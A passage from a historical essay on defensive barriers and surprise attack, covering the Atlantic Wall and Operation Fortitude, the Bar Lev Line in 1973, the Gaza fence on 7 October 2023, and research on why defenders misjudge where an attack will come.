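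Few Germans worried about the beaches further east. In 1942 the divisional commander there called major landings improbable, apparently because of offshore shoals, although small craft could cross the shoals at high tide. On 5 June 1944 Rundstedt's headquarters still did not know where between the Scheldt and Normandy the Allies would land, and saw no immediate prospect of an invasion.

### The reserves that went east

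Rundstedt had little faith in a defence that relied on concrete. In his October report he told Hitler that the coastal defences would delay and weaken an invader, but that the Germans could hold the coast only by counterattacking with strong reserves. He asked for nine fully equipped armoured and motorised divisions. In the previous twelve months 36 infantry divisions and 17 armoured or motorised ones had left the west for other fronts, although new or rebuilt units had replaced some of them.

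Hitler answered on 3 November with Directive No. 51, promising not to weaken the west any further. His high command then drew up a plan to send eight divisions from Norway, Denmark, Italy and the Balkans if the Allies invaded France. It cancelled the plan in March.

Harrison attributes the cancellation partly to the Allied landing at Anzio, south of Rome, on 22 January. The Allies stayed near the beaches for about a week, and Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, concluded that they meant to scatter the German reserves with a series of landings. If so, no theatre could safely give up troops, and the Germans would not know for some time which landing was the main one. The situation in Russia was also changing too fast for detailed planning. The new plan offered Rundstedt training and security units instead. In the first month after the invasion only one division reached him from another theatre,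 and the Germans put it on the Channel coast, not in Normandy.

A Soviet offensive led the Germans to break their November promise. On 26 March the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions were ordered to leave France and rescue an encircled army in Galicia. This left Rundstedt with one fully mobile division. The high command's own historian thought he could not have resisted an invasion then, though Harrison suspects some exaggeration.

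German strength in the west recovered quickly. Rundstedt had 58 combat divisions by June, compared with 46 in November, but 33 of them were fit only for limited defensive work. Many had horse-drawn guns, and some included battalions of former Soviet prisoners. The wall was supposed to let Germany defend the west with fewer men, and to some extent it did, but the men it freed went to Russia instead of forming the reserve that Rundstedt thought the wall required.

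### Where to put the tanks

The Navy Department Library's *Rommel and the Atlantic Wall* reproduces an account of Rommel's views that Friedrich Ruge, his naval adviser, wrote from memory in a prison camp in 1946. Rommel told his staff that Allied aircraft in North Africa had kept him and 80,000 men "nailed to the ground" for two or three days. He concluded that tanks waiting far inland would arrive too late, and that the first 24 hours would decide the battle. He wanted the armoured divisions close behind the coast, where some of their guns could reach the beaches. One or two divisions would then be in the right place, and he thought the others could get there along the coast as quickly as from the interior.

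General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who trained the armoured divisions, wanted to keep them well back from the coast, ready to move once he knew where the Allies were. Rundstedt mostly agreed, warning that the Allies were skilled at feints, so tanks near the beaches might be near the wrong ones. Georg von Sodenstern, another army commander, compared concentrating forces at the coast to putting one's head on an anvil under the smith's hammer.

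Rommel thought that air power would make any distant reserve arrive too late, so he was willing to spread the tanks thinly to have a few in place. Rundstedt, who unlike Rommel had not yet fought under Allied air superiority, believed that a large force could still arrive in time.

Hitler gave Rommel control of the armour at a meeting in March, then partly reversed the decision after Rundstedt protested in writing. The ten armoured and motorised divisions ended up under three different authorities.

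| Division | Who controlled it | Position on 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| 21st Panzer | Rommel | Around Caen |
| 2nd and 116th Panzer | Rommel | One near Amiens, the other between Rouen and Paris |
| 12th SS Panzer | High command | About 50 miles behind the Normandy coast |
| Panzer Lehr | High command | Between Le Mans, Chartres and Orléans |
| 17th SS Panzer Grenadier | High command | Within marching distance of Normandy, with assault guns but no tanks |
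| 1st SS Panzer | High command | Belgium, rebuilding after heavy losses in Russia |
| 9th, 11th and 2nd SS Panzer | Army Group G | Southern France |

In practice, "high command" meant Hitler, and nobody could send those four divisions into battle without his permission. Harrison thinks the compromise suited neither theory, because the central reserve was too small for a massed counterattack and most of the tanks were too far away to fight on the beaches. As a result, according to a British despatch in The London Gazette (1946), the panzer divisions had to fight before they could assemble, and could not strike a co-ordinated blow until it was too late.

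In early May Rommel asked for Panzer Lehr and the 12th SS to move closer to Normandy and Brittany. Rundstedt objected that this would commit his best reserves too soon, and the high command refused. Ruge says that the 12th SS then took three days to reach the battlefield. Its first units were fighting on 7 June, but the division as a whole arrived slowly enough to support Rommel's case. But Rommel had placed two of his own three panzer divisions north of the Seine, far from the landings. If he had controlled all ten panzer divisions, he would probably have put many of them in the wrong place too.

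### Patton's army group

The Allies tried to keep the Germans unsure where they would land. Under a plan called Fortitude South, British and American deception officers invented a First United States Army Group in south-eastern England that appeared to be preparing to land in the Pas de Calais. They gave the command to General George Patton, whom the Germans respected, and assigned it eleven divisions, including Canadian ones that really were in England.

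Radio operators sent scripted messages, with details as small as pay problems and emergency leave, between the army group's supposed headquarters in a code the Germans could easily break. British intelligence also used captured German spies it had turned into double agents, along with other agents, to send the Germans reports on the army group. The best known, the Spaniard Juan Pujol García, code-named Garbo by the British, invented 27 sub-agents, and the Germans paid for them. Workers put up tent camps with smoking stoves, inflatable tanks, and landing craft made of wood and canvas on oil drums.

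The British released a sick German general, Hans Cramer, after driving him past the real invasion forces in southern England and letting him think he was in the south-east. On the night of the invasion, small boats towed radar devices towards Boulogne and Cap d'Antifer, north of Le Havre, while aircraft dropped metal foil. Together they were meant to look like fleets with air cover.

Before the landing, the Allies wanted the Germans to believe that the invasion would come at Calais in mid-July. Once the Allies were ashore in Normandy, their double agents told the Germans that the landing was a diversion and that Patton had yet to sail.

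### The beaches on 6 June

Some 156,000 Allied soldiers landed by sea and air on 6 June, and about 10,000 were killed, wounded or missing. The French Ministry of Culture's *Assessment of the landings* puts losses at 1.4 per cent at Utah, 1.7 at Gold, 2.2 at Sword, 3.35 at Juno and 7 at Omaha. The Allies overcame the defences in all five sectors by evening.

The Germans had built most of their beach obstacles near the high-water mark because they expected the Allies to land at high tide. The Allies landed on a rising tide, before the water had covered the obstacles. Some of the defenders fought well. The division facing the British and Canadian beaches was much better than Allied intelligence had predicted, although one of its battalions of former Soviet prisoners ran away. At Douvres, three miles inland, 238 German airmen in a fortified radar station held out for eleven days after the landing,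 but by then the Allies had bypassed them.

Omaha was a long, curved beach below steep bluffs. Rommel had thought the Allies were likely to land there because it resembled Salerno, where they had landed in Italy. In March the Germans had moved the 352nd Infantry Division to the coast there, doubling the number of troops in the sector. The American attack stalled under German fire. Greenwald thinks that the admiral in charge, John Hall, prevented a disastrous evacuation by persuading the anxious commander of the 1st Infantry Division to wait. Small groups then climbed the bluffs and got around the German positions guarding the beach exits.

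Only 15 per cent of the installations in the 352nd Division's sector were bombproof, and the sector had hardly any mines. The high ground and the extra troops probably hurt the attackers more than the concrete did. More Allied troops would have died attacking a better wall, but Harrison doubts that it would have changed the outcome, because the Germans could not move their reserves freely under Allied air attack.

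### What kept the Fifteenth Army at Calais?

Fortitude is usually credited with holding the Fifteenth Army in the Pas de Calais for weeks while the Allies built up their strength in Normandy, and most of the army did stay. But one of its infantry divisions, the 346th, crossed the Seine within days, and the 2nd Panzer Division arrived from the Amiens area about a week after the landing. The 1st SS Panzer Division had orders to leave Belgium, but the high command stopped it on 10 June, and it reached the Caen front only at the end of the month. Garbo's admirers credit the halt to a message he had sent the night before. Around 20 June Rundstedt asked for most of the Fifteenth Army's divisions, and the high command refused. On 8 July Hitler still thought a second landing in the army's sector was probable. The 116th Panzer Division and most of the army's infantry moved only in late July or August.

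Mary Kathryn Barbier doubts that the deception deserves so much credit. According to HistoryNet's summary, her book *D-Day Deception* (2009) argues that bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy in time anyway, and that the Germans had expected the landing at Calais from the start. Garbo could only reinforce that belief, which is easier than changing it. According to the publisher's description, the Allies could have succeeded without the scheme.

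The German records support her on the months before the landing. Rundstedt was predicting an attack at the narrows in October 1943, before Patton had a fictitious army group to command. Few Germans can have seen the dummy tanks and boats. According to *The Germans in France, 1940-1944*, German aircraft seem to have made no reconnaissance flights over the Folkestone and Dover area between July 1943 and 24 May 1944. In April Krancke concluded from the photographs he had that nothing was happening in the ports of south-eastern England. The Allies also moved real Canadian troops into Kent, apparently as part of the deception. German intelligence left the move off its maps, although one of its agents had reported it.

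Barbier's argument is weaker for June and July. Damaged railways explain why divisions arrived late, but not why Hitler refused to send them. The earlier German belief that the Allies would land at Calais doesn't fully explain his refusal either, since they had already landed in Normandy. Hitler could still expect a second invasion because his intelligence service believed Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, had 78 divisions in Britain when he had 37. With 78 divisions, the Allies could have fought in Normandy and still had an army left for Calais.

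Some of the extra divisions in the German count came from the Germans' own mistakes, including counting Canadian home-defence divisions that had never left Canada. But Patton's army group gave the extra divisions a commander and a destination, and the double agents kept reporting that it was about to move. Ruge, writing from the German side, thought German knowledge of the Allied forces in southern England had done more harm than good, because it strengthened Jodl's view that Normandy was only a partial attack. Fortitude probably mattered most in the weeks after the landing, when the Germans knew where the Allies had landed but not whether it was the main attack.

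## Israel's barriers on the Suez Canal in 1973 and around Gaza in 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked across almost the whole Suez Canal, so Israeli commanders, unlike the Germans in Normandy, had no main effort to identify. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, broke through the fence around Gaza in more than a hundred places. Israel had spent heavily on both barriers, but the attackers opened them largely with water pumps, bulldozers and small drones.

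### The canal, the sand and the strongpoints

Israel took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967, and its troops stopped at the canal. The two armies then shelled each other across the water for most of three years. In 1968 and 1969 Israel built forts along its bank, called the Bar Lev Line after the chief of staff, Haim Bar-Lev. The forts cost $235 million, according to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

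The canal was the main obstacle. It was about 200 metres wide, with concrete walls rising out of the water, and Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, called it one of the best anti-tank ditches in the world. On the Israeli side, engineers had built a sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high, too steep for any vehicle. They had also laid pipes so they could pour crude oil onto the canal and set it alight. Egyptian frogmen blocked the outlets with concrete the night before the attack, though some Israelis later said that only a couple of the taps worked.

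About thirty strongpoints stood on the rampart, 7 to 10 kilometres apart, with bunkers designed to survive a 1,000-pound bomb. An armoured division of some 300 tanks waited behind them, with about a third near the canal and the rest further back. Israeli planners thought the Egyptians would need 24 to 48 hours to get through the sand and set up a sizeable bridgehead. They also expected nearly 48 hours' warning from military intelligence, enough time to call up two more armoured divisions of reservists.

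After a ceasefire in 1970, the army closed some of the strongpoints. On the day of the attack, 460 reservists from a Jerusalem infantry brigade held sixteen strongpoints, and few of the men had been in combat. The war plan called for about 800 men.

### Holding the water's edge or fighting behind it

Israeli generals had argued about the line before they built it. Bolia's *Israel and the War of Attrition* names Bar-Lev and Major General Yeshayahu Gavish as advocates of static fortifications. Generals Ariel Sharon and Israel Tal opposed the fortifications. According to the online reference page *Bar Lev Line*, Sharon and Tal thought fixed posts would only give the Egyptians permanent targets.

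An article in the Israeli army's journal, *חידת אי פינוי המעוזים בבוקר 6 באוקטובר 1973*, about why the army did not evacuate the strongpoints on the morning of 6 October 1973, describes the alternatives. In a mobile defence, armour would wait some way behind the canal, destroy whatever crossed, and quickly carry the fighting to the Egyptian side. A combined approach would keep a permanent presence on the canal but accept a temporary loss of ground to give the tanks room to manoeuvre.

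The mobile plan better suited an army that excelled at tank warfare, but it had a political weakness. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did not need to reconquer the Sinai. In 1971 he told his commanders, deliberately exaggerating, that holding even ten centimetres of the east bank would transform his diplomatic position. Defence in depth works well against an enemy who means to advance far. If he wants only a foothold, and a ceasefire may come within days, he may achieve his aim before the counterattack is ready. Gawrych quotes an Israeli colonel who said the line had two purposes, to prevent a bridgehead and to save soldiers' lives.

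In December 1968, Major General Avraham Adan, who commanded the armour in Sinai, presented a plan for 33 strongpoints along the Suez Canal to the general staff, which approved 32. Accounts differ on what the posts were for. *Bar Lev Line* describes them as lookouts for about fifteen men each that served partly as a tripwire for the tanks. Gawrych writes that the general staff expected the line to hold at all costs. The historian Abraham Rabinovich thought the line had too few men to stop an army and too many to lose as a tripwire, and the events of October 1973 support his view.

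### Washing away the rampart

The Egyptians had to move about 1,500 cubic metres of sand to make one opening wide enough for tanks. Sixty men with a bulldozer and 600 pounds of explosives needed five or six hours to do this if they were not under fire. Egyptian planners feared that the first Israeli tanks would arrive within half an hour.

Their solution was a small petrol-driven pump. Five British pumps, with hoses drawing on the canal, could wash out an opening in three hours. Replacing two of them with more powerful German pumps cut the time to two hours. Egypt bought 300 of the British pumps and 150 of the German ones.

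Egyptians credit the idea to Baki Zaki Youssef, an army engineer. According to The National's *Baki Zaki Youssef Egyptian military engineer who became a hero*, he had used high-pressure water to move sand while helping to build the Aswan High Dam. Gawrych attributes the suggestion to an unnamed "young Egyptian officer" at the end of 1971. Youssef was then 40, going by the birth date in Egypt Today's *Military engineer behind destruction of Israel's Bar Lev line dies at 88* (2018), so either "young" or the date may be imprecise.

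The attack began at 14:05 with air strikes and fire from 2,000 guns. Some 8,000 men crossed in rubber boats in the first wave, climbed the rampart, and bypassed the strongpoints to ambush Israeli tanks. Behind them, seventy teams of engineers started their pumps. Many openings in the rampart were ready within two to three hours, but in the south clay in the sand resisted the water, and elsewhere the hoses left mud a metre deep.

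The Israeli estimate of 24 to 48 hours covered establishing a bridgehead as well as cutting through the sand. Popular accounts often compare it unfairly with the two or three hours the Egyptians took to cut the sand alone. The Egyptian Second Army finished its bridges and ferries in nine hours, and the Third Army, in the south, took more than sixteen. By dawn the next day about 50,000 Egyptians and 400 tanks were across. The Israeli planners were still wrong by a factor of about two, and the Egyptians had practised with the pumps in exercises that the Israelis watched.

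Egyptian and Israeli accounts mostly agree about the crossing but much less about what happened behind the line. Egypt sent commandos by helicopter to block the roads to the canal. Egyptian writers treat these raids as very important, while Israeli writers tend to play them down. By one Israeli estimate, 1,100 of the 1,700 commandos were killed, wounded or captured. Gawrych thinks they did more than minor harm, since one company held up a reserve brigade and killed about thirty Israelis while losing 75 of its own men. Israeli pilots also overstated their success against the bridges. On 7 October the air force reported seven destroyed, but several were dummies and the Egyptians soon repaired the real ones.

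### Nine and a half hours of warning

At about 04:30 on 6 October, Israel's leaders learned from a reliable source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, though the source gave the time as 18:00. The attack came nine and a half hours after the warning, which was too little time to mobilise the reserves but enough to move the tanks already in Sinai up to the canal. Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, told the tanks to take up their final positions at 16:00, but the Egyptians had crossed the canal by then.

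The tanks drove forward anyway and ran into the Egyptian infantry. Gonen's headquarters spent hours trying to identify a main effort that did not exist. Nobody ordered a general evacuation of the strongpoints until the next day, by which time Egyptian troops had surrounded them. The strongpoints were meant to save troops, but tank crews were ambushed as they kept trying to reach the men inside. Gawrych attributes most of Israel's heavy losses in the first two days to these attempts. By late morning on 7 October the division in Sinai had about 100 of its 291 tanks left.

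### Why the reserve failed on 8 October

The first units of two reserve divisions, under Adan and Sharon, reached the front by noon on 7 October, about 22 hours after the attack began. The Egyptians had advanced only a few kilometres, so the reserves arrived in time.

But the Israeli army had drawn a risky lesson from 1967. It had built its brigades around tanks, with little infantry or artillery, because it expected aircraft to provide fire support instead. Egypt had prepared for this by equipping its infantry with rocket launchers and the Sagger, a Soviet guided missile that could destroy a tank from about a mile away. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal covered the bridgeheads. *Crossing under Fire* puts Israeli losses on both fronts over the first two days at 30 attack aircraft and 40 per cent of the armour damaged or destroyed.

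The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted a cautious attack on 8 October. Adan would sweep south along the canal, staying at least three kilometres from it to avoid the worst of the missile fire, with Sharon in support. After midnight Gonen changed the plan, hoping to reach the strongpoints and perhaps cross to the Egyptian side. He kept one of Adan's three brigades back at Qantara, in the north, and another had not yet arrived. The third advanced on a road too far from the canal, missed the Egyptian flank, and had to turn and attack head-on.

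At 11:00 one battalion of about 25 tanks attacked towards the Firdan bridge. It got within 800 metres of the canal and lost 18 tanks in a few minutes. At 13:30 two battalions tried again, but Egyptian fire stopped one of them at once. The other, also of about 25 tanks, went on alone and lost 18, and the Egyptians captured its commander. Sharon's division, which should have been supporting Adan, spent much of the day driving south and then back. Adan's division started the day with 183 tanks and ended it with about 100.

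Poor co-ordination explains much of this failure, and a proper attack by two divisions would have done better. But it would still have met massed missiles, and the Israelis had almost no infantry or artillery to suppress them. The Egyptians had dug in and did not need to advance, so the Israelis were now attacking a prepared position.

### The gap at Deversoir

Egypt's position was strong only while its troops stayed within range of their anti-aircraft missiles. Syria was losing on the Golan Heights, Israel's other front, and asked for help, so Sadat ordered an advance towards the Sinai mountain passes. On 14 October Egyptian armour attacked across open ground and lost some 250 tanks. Most of the attacking brigades came from Egypt's reserve west of the canal.

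The Bitter Lakes, a wide stretch of water about 40 kilometres long, separated the bridgeheads of the Egyptian Second and Third Armies. The Second Army's southern flank was weakly guarded at Deversoir, where the canal enters the lakes from the north. Israeli paratroopers under Sharon crossed there at 01:35 on 16 October, and about thirty tanks followed on rafts after sunrise.

Israeli troops easily seized a position on the west bank but struggled to keep a road open to it. Egyptian infantry, dug in among irrigation ditches, blocked the approach roads, and in one night an Israeli brigade lost 56 of its 97 tanks. No more Israeli tanks crossed for 37 hours, and Dayan suggested giving up. A strong Egyptian counterattack might have destroyed the small Israeli force on the west bank, but Egyptian headquarters underestimated that force and sent troops in small groups.

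Adan's division crossed during the night of 17–18 October and destroyed missile sites, which let Israeli aircraft back into the battle. By 23 October it had cut off the Third Army. Egypt's chief of staff, Saad al-Shazly, had asked to bring four armoured brigades back from the east bank to stop this, but Sadat refused to withdraw a single soldier. His refusal was a military mistake but may have been right politically, since he ended the war still holding ground in Sinai, and Egypt later recovered the whole peninsula by treaty.

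### The barrier around Gaza

In December 2021 the Israeli defence ministry announced that it had finished a new barrier around Gaza, about 65 kilometres long, at a cost of some 3.5 billion shekels (then around $1.1 billion). The barrier had an underground concrete wall with sensors, because Hamas had used tunnels to get into Israel during the 2014 war. Above ground, it had a steel fence six metres high, with cameras, radar and machine guns that soldiers fired from control rooms in nearby bases.

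The underground wall seems to have worked, since the attackers of 7 October 2023 came through and over the fence and round it by sea. That success may have encouraged the army to rely on the fence above ground. Israel365 News, summarising the army's findings, reports that commanders believed the fence would prevent any infiltration and therefore drastically cut the troops and weapons on that border. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) describes the remaining force as the minimum for everyday threats, while the army concentrated on Iran and on Hezbollah in Lebanon. Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* puts that force at a little over 700 soldiers.

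The attack began at 06:29 on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that, by the army's count, Hamas fired 3,889 rockets and flew 57 drones to cover the attack, and made 114 breaches in the fence, an average of about one every 570 metres. Another group came by sea in seven boats, and six paragliders flew over the fence. Estimates of the total number of attackers, including other armed groups and people who followed them in, range from about 5,000 to 5,600, or seven to eight for every soldier on the line.

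Hamas released video of small drones dropping explosives on cameras, communication masts and remote guns. A remote gun needs a camera to aim, a mast to carry the signal and an operator, so it stops working if any one of them is lost. With the guns and cameras out of action, men with explosives and bulldozers could open the fence in minutes.

### A plan already in Israeli hands

DW reports that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war, and that Yahya Sinwar, who became its leader in Gaza in 2017, was the main author of the plan. The Jewish Chronicle's *First Israeli report into Oct 7 published* puts the decision to attack in November 2016. By either account, Hamas was considering a large attack before Israel had finished the underground wall, so the wall cannot have been what first led it to consider attacking above ground.

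Israeli military intelligence obtained a version of Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and called it "Jericho Wall". The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the plan included a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing into Israel on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Israeli officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed her concerns.

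There were also signs shortly before the attack. According to an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, summarised by Michigan Public (2025), Hamas operatives had activated 45 Israeli SIM cards since the evening of 5 October, but had activated a similar number a year earlier without attacking. At 03:03 on 7 October the Shin Bet warned other agencies that the cards and other signs might point to an offensive, and after a briefing at 04:30 it sent a small team south. According to BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack*, the army did not raise its alert level, partly because it wanted to protect valuable intelligence sources.

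### Hours without help

The attackers targeted the army's bases as well as the villages. According to the army's report, published in February 2025, its Gaza Division was "effectively defeated for several hours". TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe* (2025) gives the period as 06:30 to 12:30. According to FDD (2025), damage to the chain of command kept the general staff from forming an accurate picture, and the staff learned only later that the division had collapsed. Pilots arrived quickly but had trouble telling soldiers, civilians and attackers apart.

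The Jewish Chronicle reported that no reinforcements arrived until about noon. This can only be true of large organised units, because police, special forces and individual officers drove south during the morning and fought where they could. Noon was too late for some villages. A survivor from Nir Oz said that the last attacker had left before the first soldier arrived. In Be'eri, according to DW's *Israeli military says it failed to protect civilians* (2024), the attackers killed more than 100 of 1,100 residents and kidnapped 32 people. Across southern Israel they killed about 1,200 people that day and took around 250 hostages.

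Most of these findings come from the army's investigation of itself. Wolf and Friling (2025) note in *7 key takeaways from the Israeli military's report* that the investigation made no recommendations, leaving those to the next chief of staff. In November 2025 a committee of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and judged several inadequate. The numbers are probably sound, but the account of who ignored which warning may still change.

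### Resistance, warning and response

| | Suez Canal, 1973 | Gaza, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the barrier | $235 million | About $1.1 billion |
| Defenders | 460 in the strongpoints, 18,000 in all of Sinai | A little over 700 |
| Attackers | About 32,000 by the first evening | 5,000 to 5,600 |
| Time to open the barrier | 2 to 3 hours for the sand, 9 to 16 or more for the bridges | Minutes |
| Warning | 9½ hours, with the wrong time of attack | About 3½ hours, from ambiguous signs |
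| Reserves in strength | About 22 hours | About 5½ hours |

The Egyptians would have suffered far heavier losses at the rampart if Israeli tanks had been firing from the top of it, as the war plan required, and the Gaza fence would have been harder to breach if its guns had been working. Each barrier could delay attackers for long only if defenders fired on them while they were opening it. At the canal, the Israelis relied for this on tanks that were not yet in position, and at Gaza on guns that depended on exposed masts. Anyone who had studied the Egyptian exercises or the Jericho Wall plan could have foreseen how the attackers would get through. The designers of Eben-Emael were less to blame for not foreseeing the method used against them, because they had never seen a hollow charge land by glider.

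Both garrisons were thin because commanders trusted the barriers and expected warning. Center for Israel Education (2025) points out that three of the army's findings about 2023 (underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs, and being unprepared) also appear in the Agranat Commission's report on the 1973 war. The 2023 warning was much weaker than the one in 1973, which named the day, but it also required a smaller response. A few hundred more soldiers awake and in position by 06:00 would not have closed 114 breaches, but they would probably have saved many lives in the villages.

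Israel responded much faster in 2023 than in 1973, but the response did less good. In 1973 the army had some 200 kilometres of desert in Sinai in which to recover from a bad start, and the Egyptians did not want to cross it. Several villages stand within two or three kilometres of the Gaza fence, and in 2023 the attackers reached them in under an hour. The army could retake the villages with reserves, but people had died before the reserves arrived. Only troops already in or beside the villages could have protected the residents, and the army had moved most of those troops elsewhere.

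## Why defenders misjudge where the attack will come

Israeli officers had a version of Hamas's plan for more than a year before 7 October 2023 and still kept most of their troops elsewhere. Historians and political scientists have studied this kind of mistake since the early 1960s. Much of their work is about when an attack will come, but some of the defenders they studied knew war was close and prepared for it in the wrong place.

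### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The American government had expected war for weeks. It could read Japan's diplomatic cipher, and it knew that Japanese troopships were moving south. On 27 November the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" to expect landings in the Philippines, Thailand or perhaps Borneo. Japan invaded all three in December.

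The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), borrowed two terms from communications engineering to explain why nobody had protected Hawaii. A signal is evidence of what the enemy is about to do. Noise is all the evidence that points elsewhere, including true reports about the enemy's other operations. The signs of an attack on Hawaii were scattered among several agencies and mixed with many more signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* names the Panama Canal as another suspected target and notes that American planners could hardly believe Japan would start a war it could not win.

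The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to her book, says that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, which is usually too late. He thought that few governments had ever been more alert than the American one, but wrote, "We just expected wrong." SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), a post on a consultancy's blog, reproduces both passages.

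The commanders in Hawaii expected the wrong method as well as the wrong place. The army commander, General Walter Short, feared sabotage by local Japanese residents, so he had his aircraft parked close together where sentries could guard them. This made the aircraft an easy target from the air. In March 1941 two air commanders on the island had correctly warned that the most likely and most dangerous attack would come from carrier aircraft, but their paper, like Percival's on Malaya, changed little.

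### Stalin looks south

In 1940 the Soviet General Staff also correctly expected the main German attack north of the Pripet Marshes, a huge area of swamp and forest that split the Soviet Union's western border in two. According to Weapons and Warfare, the staff reasoned that the Germans would threaten Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev because the Red Army would have to stand and defend them, and could be destroyed there. But Stalin thought Germany would invade mainly for economic reasons, and therefore through Ukraine.

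According to WW2 Clash's *DP-41*, a web article on the Soviet defence plan of 1941, Alexander Vasilevsky, a senior staff officer, still expected the attack in the north. The plan instead followed Stalin and General Georgi Zhukov, who had sensible reasons to expect it in the south. The south was open country, good for tanks, while the north was wooded. Ukraine had grain and raw materials, and the Caucasus oilfields lay beyond it.

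On 22 June 1941 the Germans attacked with three of their four armoured groups north of the marshes. Two of these surrounded much of the Soviet Western Front near Minsk within about a week. *Concerning the Reasons for the Defeat of the Western Front* (Komarkov, 2020) describes this as the worst sector, where the Germans destroyed the main forces of the Red Army's first line. In Ukraine, General Mikhail Kirponos had a much larger force. According to *The Southern Sector*, he came closest to carrying out the pre-war plan, in which infantry would slow the invaders and tanks would then counterattack. He lost the tank battles of late June, but the Germans did not surround his main force until September.

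Historians disagree about how much the wrong forecast harmed the Soviet defense. Kipp's *Barbarossa, Soviet Covering Forces and the Initial Period of War* describes a heated argument over Bryan Fugate's claim that the Soviet command had a realistic plan for coping with the invasion. Kirponos's experience suggests that stronger forces near Minsk would still have lost, but more slowly. Soviet troops everywhere were short of training, radios and working tanks, so a correct forecast would probably not have stopped the Germans at the border.

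### How the guess goes wrong

Defenders often judge what an enemy can do by what they could do themselves. The French made this mistake about the Ardennes in 1940. At Pearl Harbor, American officers thought the water, about 12 metres deep, was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, because their own torpedoes sank much deeper before levelling out. The Japanese had fitted theirs with wooden fins to keep them from sinking too deep. The Navy Department had told fleet commanders in June 1941 that they could no longer count on shallow water for protection, but nobody hung torpedo nets around the battleships.

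Once people hold a settled belief, they tend to fit new reports to it. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were on their way from California, so he reasonably assumed these were the aircraft and told the soldiers not to worry.

A deceiver can strengthen a defender's existing belief about where the attack will come. The Allies did this with Operation Fortitude, which reinforced the German expectation of a landing at Calais. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, reports that 110 of 131 deceptions relied on something the enemy already believed. One of its examples is the British raid on the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943. British light bombers had been flying the same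 route to Berlin for some time. On the night of the raid eight of them flew it again, and 203 German fighters went to defend Berlin. Of the 597 bombers sent to Peenemünde, 40 did not return. A German writer claimed after the war that without the ruse the British might have lost another 160.

The attacker may also change its plan after the defender has forecast it correctly. In August 1941 Hitler halted the advance on Moscow and sent Guderian's tanks south into Ukraine. Stalin expected them to continue towards Moscow and had placed a new group of armies in their way. By his own account, Zhukov had warned in late July that the Germans might turn south, and Stalin then removed him as chief of staff. The Germans closed the ring east of Kiev in mid-September and claimed about 665,000 prisoners. Stalin had also been wrong in June, when he expected the main attack in Ukraine and it came further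 north.

Warnings can also lose force as they pass from one office to another. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by early October. An army intelligence officer thought it unusual, while naval officers attributed it to Japanese thoroughness. Nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii, partly because Washington kept its codebreaking so secret.

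### Whaley's cases

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) was the first large count of surprises and deceptions. He collected every case he could find between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle. He found 68 cases from sixteen wars, although he added one too late for most of his tables. He also used 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 battles that he knew had involved neither surprise nor deception.

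Whaley defined deception by the attacker's intent and surprise by its effect on the victim, so one did not imply the other. He recorded whether the victim was wrong about the attacker's intention or about the attack's time, place, strength or style (its tactics and weapons). Victims were wrong about the place in 78 of 108 surprises (72 per cent) and about the style in 28 (26 per cent), and few were wrong about only one of the five.

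Of 67 strategic cases, 49 had both deception and surprise, 11 had surprise alone, and in 7 a deception failed to produce surprise. Attackers who threatened several places surprised defenders about the real one more often:

| Places the attacker threatened | Operations | Defender surprised about the place | Defender strongly surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 53% | 16% |
| 2 | 30 | 73% | 23% |
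| 3 or 4 | 26 | 85% | 42% |
| 5 to 8 | 7 | 100% | 71% |

Whaley's defenders were surprised in nearly three-quarters of the cases where two places were threatened, whereas guessing by coin toss would have been wrong half the time. Either deception made them do worse than chance, or he found few of the cases in which defenders guessed right. The second explanation is hard to exclude, because the operations in this table seem to come almost entirely from cases he had chosen for their surprise or deception.

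In ten of his cases, the victim obtained detailed documents about the coming attack. The victims believed all five false sets but only one of the five genuine sets.

Whaley objected to treating misleading evidence as noise, because an analyst who does so assumes that it arose by accident and will not ask whether the enemy planted it. The criticism is fair but fits Pearl Harbor poorly, because the Japanese really were sending most of their forces south and could hide the raid on Hawaii behind that much larger operation.

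He acknowledged that battles with neither surprise nor deception were heavily under-represented in his data, and that he could not estimate their true share. He warned that his tables were not proof that deception caused surprise, since generals who like deception might be better generals in other ways. He finished the work shortly before Britain and the United States began to open their secret files on wartime deception.

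Some of the coding is also open to dispute. After Hitler cancelled his invasion of England, the Germans kept pretending that it was coming. Whaley presents the British as easy dupes who believed this for more than a year. The U.S. Army manual lists the 1941 version of the pretence among failed deceptions, noting that the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to rehearse with.

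### Warning without response

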